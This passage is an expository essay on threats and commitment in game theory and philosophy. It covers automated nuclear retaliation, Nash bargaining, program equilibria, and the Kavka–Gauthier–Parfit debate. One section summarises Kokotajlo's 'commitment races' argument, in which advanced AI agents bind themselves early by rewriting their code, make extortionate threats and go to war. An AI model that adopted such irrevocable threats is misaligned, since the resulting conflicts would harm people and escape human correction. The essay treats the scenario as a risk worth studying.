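Outside an experiment, they would have had more reason to doubt it. In a later article, *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) call their effects "meaningful but modest" and explain why it is hard to prove that a threat is automated. A state is unlikely to show its source code to an enemy, who might find a weakness in it. And if automation makes threats more effective, a state can gain by pretending to have it. Such claims predate the technology. Slantchev recalls that the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev told Americans that his rockets would fly automatically if there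 was a fight over Berlin.

A state could try to support its claim by publicly testing the system or having its leader publicly vouch for it. Schwartz and Horowitz think even a partly believed claim may make a target consider backing down. Their experiments did not test this, because every participant read that intelligence agencies had confirmed the threat.

### What binding can cost

An automatic system may punish a target that has complied. On 26 September 1983, a Soviet early-warning system falsely reported an American missile attack. Schwartz and Horowitz recount that the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, suspected a computer error and did not pass the warning on. A fully automated system would have had no one to question the warning. Slantchev argues that a warning system sensitive enough to catch a real attack will sometimes react to something harmless, such as a satellite falling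 into the atmosphere.

If a machine in the demand game mistakenly punishes one in ten complying targets, complying is worth −3.3 to the target instead of −3. The chance of punishment after a refusal must then be above 55 per cent, instead of 50, to make complying the better choice. If punishing lowers the threatener's payoff by 60, and a mistaken punishment also loses it the 5 it would have gained, the machine is worth −1.5 to the threatener on average even if every target complies. The machine is worth having only if it mistakenly punishes fewer than one in 13 complying targets.

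Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the fear of accidents might help the threatener by making the target more anxious to back down. It would do so only if backing down reduced the risk, as it does with a black box that stops when the target complies. If an accident is just as likely after compliance, the target has less reason to comply.

Hacking is another danger, since an outsider might set off the punishment or disable it. People also tend to trust computers too much, which could lead an officer in Petrov's position to accept the machine's report. With systems based on machine learning, it is also harder to see how they reach a decision, and there is very little data from nuclear war to train them on.

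Letting a person stop the machine is a safeguard, but it also gives the threatener a way to avoid carrying out the threat. American bombers in the Cold War operated under a cautious version of this safeguard. In a crisis, Slantchev explains, they flew to points outside Soviet territory and turned back unless they received an explicit order to attack. A breakdown in communications, whether accidental or caused by Soviet jamming, would therefore have prevented an attack. Perimeter, by contrast, treated a broken link after a nuclear explosion as a sign that the leaders were dead.

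The choice between safety and commitment is hardest when the system works perfectly and the target refuses anyway. In the Estonian scenario, NATO aircraft might take off because ministers did not believe the threat, or because they felt bound to defend an ally. Russia would then gain nothing by launching a nuclear weapon at a country that could fire back. Putin would have good reason to stop the launch if he still could, and the ministers would have been right to doubt him. If he had no way to stop it, both countries would suffer a punishment that neither wanted.

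## What happens when both sides can commit?

Perimeter bound only the Soviet side. A target can often bind itself too, for instance by publicly promising an ally that it will never give in. The outcome then depends on who committed first and on what each side knew about the other at the time.

### Nash's bargaining model

The mathematician John Nash analysed mutual threats in *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (1953). In his model, two parties first choose what each will do if they fail to agree, and then bargain. Nash recognised that a threatener would not usually want to carry out its threat, so he assumed that something would force it to.

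Nash's solution is the agreement that maximizes the product of the two parties' gains over what each would get without an agreement. If they are dividing something like money, each receives its no-agreement payoff plus half of their combined gain from agreeing.

Suppose two parties have 10 units to divide. If neither has made a threat, both get 0 without an agreement, so they split the units 5 to 5. Now suppose one party has bound itself to a punishment that would take 1 unit from itself and 6 from the other, as in the demand game. Without an agreement, they would end up with −1 and −6, so agreeing to share the 10 units improves their combined result by 17, or 8.5 each. The threatener gets −1 + 8.5 = 7.5, and the target gets −6 + 8.5 = 2.5. If the threatener could not bind itself, the target would disregard the threat and each would get 5, so credibility is worth 2.5 units to the threatener.

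More generally, if carrying out a threat would reduce the threatener's payoff by *C* and the target's by *D*, the threatener gains (*D* − *C*)/2 by committing to it. Once enforcement is certain, comparing the two losses therefore determines how much the threat is worth, though Schelling was right that the comparison doesn't show whether a target should believe a threat. Committing to a punishment that reduced both sides' payoffs by 6 would gain the threatener nothing.

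If both parties commit to the same kind of threat, each would get −7 without an agreement, and they again settle on 5 each. A party that dropped its threat alone would get only 2.5. The threats do no harm in Nash's model, because the parties always agree and so never carry them out.

Nash's assumption about enforcement removes the question of why anyone would punish. Myerson reports that Selten pointed this out in 1964, a year before publishing his paper on subgames. Selten noted that Schelling had raised important questions about how people commit themselves, and that cooperative game theory had assumed those questions away. The assumption can be easier to defend when people deal with each other repeatedly. In *A Dynamic Reinterpretation of Nash Bargaining With Endogenous Threats*, Abreu and Pearce (2015) extend Nash's approach to games without a fixed end and find that enforcing threats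 is much less of a problem there.

### When commitments collide

Schelling was less optimistic about both sides committing at the same time. If neither knows what the other is doing, they may bind themselves to demands that cannot both be met. The economist Vincent Crawford first modeled this formally in 1982. In his model, both sides make demands at once, and each learns only afterwards how much it would lose by backing down.

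A simple case shows why careful negotiators might still take the risk. Two sides have 100 units to divide, and each may try to commit to demanding 80. Each attempt succeeds with probability *q*, independently of the other. If only one side succeeds, it gets 80 and the other gets 20. If neither succeeds, they split equally, and if both succeed, both get 0.

At *q* = 0.5, a side can expect the following:

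| | Other side tries to commit | Other side stays flexible |
|---|---|---|
| **Tries to commit** | 37.5 | 65 |
| **Stays flexible** | 35 | 50 |

Each side does better by trying to commit, whatever the other side does, so both try. A quarter of negotiations then collapse, and each side expects 37.5 instead of the 50 it would get if both stayed flexible, which makes this a prisoner's dilemma.

For other values of *q*, a side whose opponent tries to commit expects 50(1 − *q*²) if it also tries and 50 − 30*q* if it stays flexible. Trying is therefore better whatever the other side does, as long as *q* is below 0.6.

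When *q* is above 0.6, a side would rather stay flexible if it knew the other was trying to commit, so each wants to commit first. If neither can go first, there is an equilibrium in which each tries to commit with probability 0.6/*q*. Both commitments then hold 36 per cent of the time, causing a collapse, and each side's expected payoff is 32. As commitments become more reliable, each side tries less often but succeeds more often when it does, so the collapse rate stays the same.

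Tore Ellingsen and Topi Miettinen reached a harsher conclusion in 2008, in a model where negotiators choose how much to demand and pay a small cost to commit. Pei (2025), in *Commitment, Conflict, and Status Quo in Bargaining*, restates their argument for the case where commitments are certain to hold. Suppose committing costs 1 unit and two flexible sides would split 100 units equally. Committing to 50 or less is pointless because it costs 1 and never brings more than staying flexible. Each side therefore expects the other to stay flexible or demand more than half.

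A side that commits to demanding 80 gets 79 after the cost if its opponent is flexible and loses 1 if its opponent has committed. It would do better in both cases by committing to demand all 100 with probability 0.8 and otherwise staying flexible. It could then expect to get 89.2 against a flexible opponent and to lose at most 0.8 against a committed one. The same reasoning rules out every other demand between 50 and 100, leaving only the demand for all 100.

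A demand for everything also makes conflict harder to avoid. If the other side's commitment holds, a flexible side gets nothing, so it has nothing to lose by trying to commit as well. Ellingsen and Miettinen found that when attempts can fail, both sides try. If each attempt succeeds with probability *q*, conflict follows with probability *q*², or in 81 per cent of negotiations when *q* = 0.9. If the sides split equally whenever both attempts fail, each can then expect only 9.5 out of 100 on average, before subtracting the small cost of trying.

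Incompatible commitments may also delay agreement instead of preventing it. In Ellingsen and Miettinen's *Tough negotiations* (2014), commitments wear off at random times. The two sides start with incompatible demands, wait until one commitment lapses, and then agree. The faster commitments wear off, the more equal the agreement.

If both sides can back down and know how much they would lose by doing so, commitment typically affects only how they divide the gains, according to the survey of earlier models in Chlaß and Miettinen's *Commitment in Sequential Bargaining* (2025). With more than two parties, the outcome also depends on the voting rule. *Commitment and Conflict in Multilateral Bargaining* finds that a wasteful equilibrium always exists if everyone has to agree, but never under majority rule. A majority can leave out a member who asks for too much, which is impossible when there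 are only two parties.

### Why people often avoid the collision

In Myerson's model of ownership, two people can each claim an asset worth 99, and if both claim it, each loses 1. If neither has a better right to it, there is an equilibrium in which each claims it 99 per cent of the time and gains nothing on average. If both think it belongs to one of them, that person claims it and the other defers. This works even if both are selfish, because someone who expects the owner to claim the asset would lose 1 by claiming it too.

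Chlaß and Miettinen found something similar in the laboratory. Pairs of participants divided 12 euros in an ultimatum game, and if they failed to agree, the proposer got 2 euros and the responder nothing. In one version, the responder could first commit to a minimum share. A selfish responder should have demanded 10 euros, but responders typically committed to about half. In another version, both players could commit, and both chose demands close to an equal split. In the late rounds of both versions, pairs wasted almost no money, whereas rejections were still costly in the ordinary ultimatum game.

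This is encouraging, but the experiment did not directly test the models in which commitments conflict. Its commitments were certain to hold, and the standard theory predicted that proposers would not commit, because they could only lose by committing. An equal split was also an obvious point of agreement, and two governments disputing a border, or a robber and a bank teller, have nothing comparable.

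Precedent can create such a meeting point over time. In Pei's model, the same two sides bargain repeatedly, and when neither commits, they repeat their last division. If one side stays flexible, the other might take everything and set a precedent for later rounds. Each side can protect itself by committing to half, which would not protect it in a single round. Pei proves that if both sides are patient and committing reduces their payoffs only slightly, there are equilibria in which they demand equal shares in almost every round.

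### Committing to ignore threats

In the demand game, a target might commit to refusing every demand, whatever the punishment. The philosopher Derek Parfit called an agent who always refuses in this way a "threat-ignorer". If the threatener sees this commitment before making its own, it makes no threat, because committing to punish would only get it −1. The target then gets 0 instead of −3.

If the threatener bound itself first, both sides suffer, as in Schelling's example of the driver and the traffic officer. The following table covers the case in which each side chooses without seeing the other's choice, with the threatener's payoff first:

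| | Target stays flexible | Target commits to refuse |
|---|---|---|
| **Threatener binds itself** | (5, −3) | (−1, −6) |
| **Threatener does not** | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |

A flexible target is assumed to learn whether the threatener is bound before it answers. If the threatener doesn't see the target's commitment to refuse, that commitment makes no difference when the threatener is not bound and leaves the target worse off by 3 when the threatener is bound. Committing to refuse can therefore help the target only if the threatener notices in time.

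Threateners may also know how common it is for targets to always refuse, even if they can't recognise which ones will. A threatener gains from binding itself only if the threat works more than 1/6 of the time, so it is deterred only if more than 5/6 of targets will always refuse.

Suppose that 80 out of 100 targets have committed to refuse. Threateners still gain slightly by binding themselves, so the 80 lose 6 each and the other 20 comply and lose 3 each, or 540 in total. If none had committed, all 100 would have complied and lost only 300. If 90 had committed, threateners would give up and nobody would lose anything, including the ten targets who took no risk. A policy such as refusing ransoms can therefore work well if nearly everyone follows it, but very badly if only most people do.

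### Commitment races

If the side that commits first wins, both sides have a reason to hurry. In *The "Commitment Races" problem*, the AI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo (2019) argued that this could lead advanced AI systems into disastrous conflicts. He was concerned with agents that choose entirely by expected consequences, regardless of whether someone's past wrongdoing created their present options. He called such agents both bullies and cowards, because they make threats whenever doing so is likely to benefit them and give in whenever resisting would leave them worse off.

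The standard illustration is Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who visibly throws away the steering wheel forces the other to swerve. If both throw theirs away at the same moment, they crash.

The order that matters is the order in which agents learn about each other, which may differ from chronological order. An agent that works out what the other side has committed to will adapt to it, so learning more can weaken its position. Both agents would gain if both thought carefully before committing, but each has a reason to commit before it has finished thinking.

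For the same reason, being easy to predict can be an advantage. *Factors of extortion scenarios* describes an AI system that can predict people perfectly while they cannot predict it. The people may benefit, because they can make commitments that the AI can verify, while the AI cannot prove its own to them.

Kokotajlo imagined two artificial general intelligences that each decide early on to punish anyone who bullies them. One considers it bullying to demand more than Nash's bargaining solution allows. The other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which divides the gains in proportion to the most each side could hope for. They go to war when they meet years later.

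The two rules can differ considerably. Suppose there are 100 units to divide, but the second side can use at most 50 of them. Nash's rule gives each side 50. The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule divides the units in proportion to the most each side could gain, 100 to 50, so the first side gets about 67 and the second about 33. If each side has committed to fight for the share that its preferred rule gives it, the first may demand about 67 and the second 50, for a total of about 117, even though each considers its own demand fair.

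One objection is that highly intelligent agents would see the danger and choose better commitments. Kokotajlo replied that the pressure to commit early could make them act before they were wise enough. Another objection is that brutal threats and costly fights are fairly rare among people today. He answered that an AI may be able to bind itself just by changing its code, may be harder to retaliate against than a person, and may have less reason to worry about its reputation.

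A side can also protect itself by refusing to look at what the other side has committed to. If one driver puts on a blindfold, it is pointless for the other to throw away the steering wheel. But the drivers can still crash if they misjudge each other, for example if one throws away the wheel without realising that the other is blindfolded and means to drive straight on.

The most substantial reply is that a sensible agent can prevent the other side from gaining by committing early. Suppose two agents are dividing 10 units and the first insists on 6. The second thinks 5 is fair, so it accepts with a probability slightly below 5/6. The first agent then expects slightly less than 5, which is worse than if it had asked for 5. Insisting earlier or more firmly makes no difference. If the first agent sincerely has a different idea of fairness, the deal fails about one time in six, whereas it would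 fail every time if the second agent refused any share below 5.

This works less well against punishment. In the demand game, a target can make binding threats unprofitable by complying with them less than one time in six. But against a threatener that is already bound, the target then loses about 5.5 on average, only slightly less than the 6 it would lose by always refusing.

The reply also assumes that the other side will adjust to the target's policy. But the other side may have committed to punishing agents that use the "wrong" standard of fairness, hoping that they will adjust instead. Each side would then be trying to change the other's behavior in the same way. Highly capable agents might all settle on one standard, but nobody has shown that they must. One partial remedy is a compulsory delay before commitments take effect, which would give both sides time to notice a clash. Another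 is surrogate goals, which aim to make threats less harmful if they are carried out.

Kokotajlo was not certain that commitment races were a big problem, but thought the stakes justified much more work on them. His argument is strongest for agents that can bind themselves firmly before they know whom they will meet, and weaker for agents that can inspect each other before committing or make their commitments depend on what they find.

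### Programs that can read each other

Computer programs can make such conditional commitments. In *Program Equilibrium* (2004), Moshe Tennenholtz considered games in which each player submits a program to act on its behalf, and each program can read the other's code before choosing an action.

For the prisoner's dilemma, he proposed a program that cooperates if the other program is an exact copy of it and defects otherwise. If both players submit it, both cooperate and, with the payoffs used earlier, each gets 3. If one player submits anything else, the other's program defects, and the player who switched gets at most 1. Cooperation is therefore an equilibrium even though the players meet only once.

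Tennenholtz extended this to any game with a finite number of choices. Each player can submit a program that carries out an agreed plan if everyone else has submitted the same text. If one player has not, the program limits that player's payoff to its threat point, which corresponds to the guaranteed payoff in the folk theorem for repeated games. No player then gains by deviating, so any plan that gives each player at least its threat point can be an equilibrium. The result resembles the folk theorem, but the players don't need to interact again.

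The programs carry out punishments that the players might not want to inflict when the time comes. The players cannot reconsider after reading the other side's code, because the computer runs what they submitted.

Tennenholtz's construction is fragile. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) points out that two programs with the same purpose but slightly different text will defect against each other. Other researchers have designed programs that cooperate if they can prove that the opponent will cooperate. These programs tolerate differences in the text, but proving anything about a large neural network may be impossible.

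Another approach is to run the other program and copy what it does. If both programs did this, they would simulate each other forever. To prevent that, each can cooperate outright with a small probability, say 0.1, and simulate the other otherwise. The chain of simulations then ends after about nine steps on average, and both programs cooperate.

With three players, it is harder to know whom to punish. In an example from Cooper and colleagues, one player can take 3 units from either of the others and give them to the third, to discourage them from defecting. If it simulates one opponent and the result is a defection, that doesn't show whether the opponent defected first or was punishing the other. Cooper and colleagues show that programs can solve this problem if they all have access to the same random numbers. Without those, simulation can still handle this example, but it cannot produce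 every equilibrium that Tennenholtz's method can.

### Conditional commitments without computers

People make conditional commitments too, for example when a shop promises to match any competitor's price. *A commitment folk theorem* (Kalai et al., 2010) shows how such commitments can contradict each other. Suppose two shops each advertise a product for $500 and promise to undercut any competitor by $50. No pair of prices can satisfy both promises, since each price would have to be $50 below the other.

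One solution is to make each side's commitment depend on the other side's commitment instead of the action that results from it. For example, each spouse in a divorce can hire a flexible or a tough lawyer. A tough lawyer is always aggressive. A flexible lawyer cooperates only with another flexible lawyer, so each spouse has a reason to hire a flexible one.

Kalai and colleagues prove a folk theorem for two players who can also decline to commit. Their method covers cases in which the players would need to take turns winning but meet only once. In one such game, both get 2 if they fight. If only one fights, that player gets 10 and the other gets 0. If neither fights, both get 0. If each player decided independently whether to fight, with the same probability, they could average at most 3.125 each, because sometimes both would fight or both would give way. With a joint lottery that neither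 can rig, they can pick one winner and average 5 each.

These results assume that the players know each other's payoffs, but real threateners and their targets often don't. In *Commitment games with conditional information revelation*, DiGiovanni and Clifton (2022) add devices that reveal private information only if the other side's commitment meets certain conditions. A tough challenger could use one to prove that it would attack, without exposing its weaknesses to a defender that might exploit them. DiGiovanni and Clifton prove a folk theorem for this setting and give conditions under which the players can avoid all waste without a mediator.

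### Why threats can still work

The folk theorems show that good outcomes are possible, but they don't rule out extortion. In the demand game, program equilibria range from full compliance to no extortion, much like those of the repeated game.

Full compliance is an equilibrium if the threatener's program punishes any target whose program would refuse. The target then does best to submit a program that complies. No extortion is also an equilibrium if the target's program refuses whatever the threatener submits and the threatener's program does not punish the refusal. Being able to read the code makes both commitments credible, but it does not favour either side.

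Simulation can even make new threats possible, because a target that can simulate the threatener can check whether it would punish instead of taking its word. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) cites work by Kovarik and colleagues showing that simulation can help agents cooperate when distrust is the only obstacle, but can also make them worse off by enabling new threats.

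The players also have to settle on the same equilibrium. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024) points out that most work on program games studies the equilibria, not what happens when players fail to coordinate on one. Suppose the threatener submits the program that punishes every refusal, expecting the target to comply, while the target submits the program that always refuses, expecting no punishment. Each program is part of an equilibrium, but together they give the threatener −1 and the target −6.

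## If it was rational to make a threat, is it rational to carry it out?

Someone who has set up a program to punish refusals, and can no longer stop it, has nothing left to decide when the target refuses. Most threateners have no such program. They can only decide in advance to punish a refusal, and mean it. That decision may be well worth making if the target can tell that they mean it. Since the 1970s, philosophers have argued about whether the fact that it was worth making gives a threatener a reason to punish once the target has refused.

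### Kavka's paradoxes

*Some Paradoxes of Deterrence* (Kavka, 1978) describes a nation that can prevent a nuclear attack only by intending to retaliate. It can't bluff, because its rival would probably find out through leaks or spies. A sincere intention would very likely keep the rival from attacking. But if the attack came anyway, retaliation would kill many millions of innocent people, and the nation knows it would then have conclusive moral reasons not to retaliate.

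So it can be right to intend something that would be wrong to do. Most people assume the opposite. A man whose murder plan fails only because his victim dies of a heart attack first seems as bad as a murderer. But intentions usually matter because of the acts they lead to, whereas a deterrent intention also changes what someone else does. If it succeeds, the intended act never happens. Kavka called this kind of influence an "autonomous effect" of an intention.

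Kavka also argued that a rational and morally good agent could not form this intention, however much good forming it would do. Such an agent sees that it would have conclusive reasons not to retaliate. It can vow to retaliate, but that is only trying to form the intention. To succeed, it would have to become less rational or less good.

The same problem arises for a selfish agent. In the demand game, a sincere intention to punish that works nine times out of ten would be worth 4.4 on average, as much as a binding threat. But an agent that knows it would not punish cannot sincerely intend to.

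Kavka admitted that such cases are rare, since bluffing usually has some chance of success. David Lewis, in *Devil's Bargains and the Real World* (1984), also stressed that deterrence is not always paradoxical. Sometimes even forming the intention is wrong, because it is too risky or unlikely to work.

### The toxin puzzle

Kavka's *The Toxin Puzzle* (1983) raises the problem in a case that doesn't involve war or morality. A billionaire offers you a million dollars if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink a vial of toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin would make you painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. You don't have to drink it to get the money, which will be in your account hours before you're due to drink.

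Kavka thought a rational person could not form this intention. Levy (2009) sets out Kavka's reasoning in *On the Rationalist Solution to Gregory Kavka's Toxin Puzzle*. By tomorrow afternoon you will already have the money or not, and drinking won't change that. You will therefore have no good reason to drink and a substantial reason not to. You know this tonight, and you cannot intend to do something you believe is so plainly irrational, so you don't get the money.

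As with a threat, the intention is worth having but not worth carrying out. But someone who wins the million and then drinks the toxin is still better off than if the offer had never been made, whereas a threatener has to decide whether to punish only when its threat has gained it nothing.

### Gauthier's first answer

David Gauthier defended carrying out threats in his 1984 article *Deterrence, Maximization, and Rationality*. As MacIntosh summarises the theory in *Assuring, Threatening, a Fully Maximizing Theory of Practical Rationality*, an intention is rational if forming it has the best expected results, and an act is rational if it was rational to intend it.

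On this view, a threatener whose target has refused should punish if the threat was a good bet. It should hold back only if it finds that it misjudged the odds, for instance because nothing could have influenced this target. In the demand game, even a threat with a one-in-five chance of working would be a good bet, since it is worth 0.2 on average.

Lewis agreed that it could be rational to intend to retaliate, but denied that this made retaliation rational. Gauthier replied that nobody can consistently accept a policy and reject the actions it requires. Parfit, in *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality* (2001), answered that such policies do not require the actions. Deterrence works through the intention, and retaliation happens only if deterrence fails, as an unwelcome side effect of the policy. Someone may be right to take a medicine that causes headaches and still have no reason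 to want the headache. A threatener has even less reason to want to punish, because it can still choose not to.

### The harvest

Ten years later, Gauthier took back much of what he had said about threats, but he still thought it rational to keep one's word in other cases. His *Assure and Threaten* (1994) begins with a story adapted from David Hume. A farmer's crops will be ready next week, and his neighbour's a week later. Both would do better if they helped each other, but the neighbour will help only if he expects help in return. The farmer is about to sell his farm and retire to Florida. He has no reputation to protect and no feelings for the neighbour, so once he has received help, returning it would only make him worse off. The neighbour knows this and doesn't help, so each harvests alone.

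Suppose help is worth 3 to the person who receives it and costs 1 to give. The farmer gets 0 by harvesting alone, 2 if he and his neighbour help each other, and 3 if he accepts help without returning it. Gauthier assumes that the farmer is a poor liar, so only a sincere assurance will persuade the neighbour. To give one, the farmer must intend to return the help. He might change his mind later, but he cannot plan to give a sincere assurance and then break it. His best available plan is to give the assurance and keep it, which brings him 2.

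Gauthier concludes that it is rational for the farmer to return the help. In his view, the farmer should compare keeping his word with never having given it, which would have left him with 0. He should ignore the 3 he could get by breaking it, because a farmer who took it into account could not have given the assurance.

Gauthier thinks that if the farmer wants his life to go as well as possible, he should judge a way of deliberating by all its effects, including the assurances it lets him give. An opponent could reply that the farmer should turn himself into someone who returns help, even though returning it is irrational, but Gauthier thinks this mistakes what makes a way of deliberating rational. For the same reason, he would drink the toxin. He points out that it would be worth spending a night strapped to a couch, with a tube set to deliver the toxin in the morning, if that were the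 only way to win the million, and that simply deciding to drink would be less unpleasant. But this shows only that the decision would be worth making, because someone who has merely decided to drink still has a choice in the morning, unlike someone strapped to a couch.

Gauthier does not think people should keep every assurance. Someone might promise to meet a friend no matter what, forgetting that he needs the time to prepare for an important interview. If missing the meeting would be only a minor inconvenience to the friend, he should break the promise, because keeping it would leave him worse off than if he had promised nothing. But a buyer who offers $100 for something the owner would have sold for $50 should still pay the $100, as long as it is worth that much to him, because nobody would deal with a buyer who felt free to back out whenever he learned he had offered more than he needed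 to.

### The shared lane

To see whether the same reasoning supports threats, Gauthier imagines two farms that share a lane to the public road. The owners have always maintained it together. Now the farther farmer plans to stop, because the nearer farmer needs the lane and will have to maintain it anyway. The nearer farmer threatens to let it fall into disrepair. He would prefer to share the work, but he would rather do it all himself than have no usable lane.

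Suppose the neighbour stops helping despite the threat. If the farmer carries out the threat, he loses the lane. If he had never made it, he would be maintaining the lane alone, which he prefers to losing it. Carrying out the threat therefore leaves him worse off than if he had never made it, so it fails the test that the harvest assurance passed.

The demand game gives the same result. The table shows what each party ends up with once the neighbour has helped with the harvest, or once the target has refused. The first row shows what that party would have had if it had said nothing.

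| | Farmer's assurance | Threat in the demand game |
|---|---|---|
| **Never made** | 0 | 0 |
| **Made and kept** | 2 | −1 |
| **Made and broken** | 3 | 0 |

With both assurances and threats, breaking one's word gives a payoff 1 higher than keeping it. But by the time someone has to keep an assurance, it has already worked, whereas a threatener has to punish only if the threat has failed.

This is also why Gauthier gave up his earlier view. The threatener had good reason to expect a gain when it made the threat, but after the refusal it knows that the threat was a mistake. If it punishes anyway, it ignores what it has learned. A rational agent cannot intend to do what it knows would be irrational, so Gauthier concluded that such an agent could not sincerely make the threat.

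He recognised that this reasoning also rules out some useful assurances. In another version of the harvest story, the farmer gets 5 by working alone. If he and his neighbour help each other, he gets 8 with probability 0.8 and 0 with probability 0.2, or 6.4 on average. But if he is unlucky, returning the help will leave him worse off than if he had given no assurance, so he won't return it. The neighbour gets 9 by working alone, 10 if the farmer returns his help and 0 if he does not. Helping therefore gives the neighbour only 8 on average, so he stays at home. Both would do better if the farmer could commit to returning the help even if he was unlucky.

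### Threats as part of a policy

Gauthier's solution was to consider general policies as well as single assurances and threats. A firm might have a policy of retaliating whenever a competitor cuts prices. One act of retaliation may cost the firm more than it gains, even after counting the effect on its reputation. But if the firm is still better off than it would have been without the policy, Gauthier thinks it is rational to retaliate.

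Suppose a threatener adopts such a policy and plays the demand game with ten targets in turn. The first nine comply, which gives it 45, and the last refuses. If it punishes the last target, it ends up with 44, compared with 0 if it had never had the policy. By Gauthier's test, punishing is rational. An appeal to reputation cannot justify this punishment, because no targets remain to be influenced.

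The test rules out what Gauthier calls apocalyptic threats, which would be disastrous for the threatener to carry out. Suppose that the threatener loses 100 by punishing, instead of 1, and that each threat has a 99 per cent chance of working. Each threat is then worth 3.95 on average. But if the first nine targets comply and the tenth refuses, punishing would turn a gain of 45 into a loss of 55, and the threatener would have done better with no policy at all. Punishing would therefore be irrational, and a rational agent that foresaw this could not sincerely make the threat. A threat of all-out nuclear retaliation seems to be of this kind, so the appeal to policies does not help with the case that started the debate.

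Even for smaller threats, it is hard to see why past gains should matter. Imagine two threateners, each facing ten targets, the last of whom has just refused. One has collected 45 from the other nine. The other was refused by all nine and punished each of them, losing 9 in total. Punishing the last target would cost each threatener 1 and gain them nothing. By Gauthier's test, the successful threatener should punish and the unsuccessful one should not. Gauthier could reply that the successful one has its 45 only because it was ready to punish. But that readiness has already brought in the money, and punishing the last target would add nothing to it.

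Gauthier also suggested that fully rational people might not make threats at all. The rational response to a likely threatener may be a policy of resisting threats, which would make threatening pointless. He did not develop the idea. Like any commitment to refuse, such a policy helps only if threateners learn of it in time.

### Parfit's island and Schelling's robber

Parfit does not discuss *Assure and Threaten* in his essay, which he finished in 1994. He argues against Gauthier's claim, made in other work, that an act is rational if it comes from a disposition that it is in the agent's interest to have.

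In his main example, two men live on a desert island, and neither can hide his intentions. One keeps threatening to set off a bomb, hoping to make the other his slave, and he is disposed to carry out his threats. The other can stay free only by becoming disposed to ignore threats, so he does. Then the man with the bomb has a momentary lapse and threatens to blow them both up unless the other gives him a coconut. If the other man refuses, both will die.

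According to Parfit, Gauthier at first accepted that refusing would be rational, since the threat-ignorer had good reason to acquire his disposition. Gauthier later narrowed his claim, holding that it is rational to act on a disposition only if one can still believe that acquiring it made one's life go better. A threat-ignorer who is about to die for refusing to give up a coconut can no longer believe this.

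Parfit then changed the example so that the threat-ignorer would have died some time ago without his disposition. The disposition has made his life go better overall, even if it kills him today, so Gauthier's narrower claim still implies that he should refuse to hand over the coconut. In this version, rescuers have also just landed on the beach, so he will soon be free if he hands it over. It would be absurd for him to die because his disposition was once useful. The example also counts against Gauthier's defence of policies, which likewise lets past benefits justify a present loss.

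Gauthier could avoid this result by requiring that the disposition still benefit the agent at the time of the act. But then he could no longer defend keeping promises. Being trustworthy benefits the farmer only until he receives help, just as a readiness to punish benefits a threatener only until the target refuses.

Parfit's other case comes from Schelling. A robber threatens to start killing a man's children unless the man opens his safe. The man takes a drug that makes him wildly irrational briefly. Threats no longer work on him, so the robber has reason to leave. While drugged, the man burns his manuscripts because he wants to preserve them, and beats his children because he loves them. It was rational to take the drug, but Parfit denies that these acts are rational.

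Gauthier replied that the acts benefit the man, because they convince the robber that threats are useless. Parfit therefore added that the robber saw the man take the drug and already knows what it does. The acts now have only bad effects, but on Gauthier's view they are still rational because they come from a useful disposition. Gauthier was willing to say that ordinary ideas about rationality are sometimes mistaken, and added that he and Parfit were using "rationality" as a technical term. Parfit objected that Gauthier could not both correct the ordinary idea and give the word his own meaning.

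Gauthier also argued that people would be better off if they accepted his view of rationality. Parfit answered that a belief can be useful without being true, which Gauthier had already conceded. If a demon rewarded people for holding false beliefs about rationality, it would be rational to hold them, but they would still be false.

Parfit's examples show that a useful disposition can lead to irrational acts. Once its target has refused, a threatener has even less excuse than the drugged man, because it can still think clearly about what punishing would achieve.

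### Does a rational plan have only rational parts?

The toxin puzzle is a harder test for Parfit's side, because someone who wins the million and drinks the toxin ends up better off. Levy accepts that intending to drink and then drinking is a better plan than doing neither. He also accepts, for the sake of argument, Gauthier's point that nobody can plan to form the intention and then drop it. But he denies that this makes drinking rational.

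Gauthier judges a plan by comparing its outcome with another plan's. Levy argues that, by the same standard, one should judge an act by comparing its outcome with another act's. Drinking the toxin is then irrational, because it brings a day of pain and no money, while not drinking brings no pain. A rational plan can therefore include an irrational act, unless Gauthier can explain why every act in a rational plan is rational. Levy finds no such explanation in Gauthier's work.

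Some who defend drinking the toxin say that forming the intention to drink it amounts to a promise to oneself. Levy replies that a promise made only to get rich creates at most a practical obligation, and that the practical reason to avoid a day of pain outweighs it.

This shows that Gauthier needs an argument for starting from plans, though it does not prove that he is wrong to do so. If Levy is right about the toxin, the case for carrying out a failed threat is even weaker, because the plan has not benefited the person who made the threat.

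### Changing what one wants

MacIntosh thinks that neither of Gauthier's theories justifies keeping assurances or carrying out threats. Both theories judge an intention by how well it serves the agent's desires. Once an intention has influenced the other party, the agent would do better to replace it with an intention to do whatever now best serves those desires, and the theories seem to recommend doing so. Other people can foresee this, so they won't trust the original intention. MacIntosh calls this the reversion problem.

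His solution is for the agent to change its desires before making the threat. In the demand game, the threatener would acquire a desire for revenge strong enough to outweigh what it would lose by punishing. It could then sincerely intend to punish, and would have no reason to change back after a refusal, because changing back would stop it from getting what it now wanted. The agent can limit the new desire to targets that a threat had some chance of influencing.

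MacIntosh argues that a fully rational agent's desires would change when the change served its existing desires, much as its beliefs change in response to evidence. It would therefore need no drug or hypnotist to change them. He compares this with growing up, when adults reward children for caring about fairness and many children come to want fairness for its own sake.

He also argues that rival theories contradict themselves. If hypnosis could give a threatener a sincere intention to punish, a theory that recommends whatever best serves the agent's aims would recommend the hypnosis. But if the theory also forbids intending irrational acts, MacIntosh thinks it must forbid the hypnosis too, because the hypnosis would produce such an intention. Parfit's treatment of the robber suggests that the hypnosis, like the drug, can be rational even if the state it produces is not, which would avoid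 the contradiction.

Even if desires can change in this way, the proposal does not justify carrying out the original threat. Like Frank's account of anger, it gives an agent a reason to acquire a taste for revenge before the target answers. A threatener that still has its old desires after a refusal would gain nothing by acquiring new ones, because doing so would make it lose 1 as judged by its current desires.

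### Intending to punish without having a reason to

Kroon (1996), in *Deterrence and the Fragility of Rationality*, offers an explanation of sincere threats that does not require the agent's preferences to change. He argues against Kavka and the later Gauthier, who both held that a rational agent could not intend to retaliate if it knew that retaliation would be irrational.

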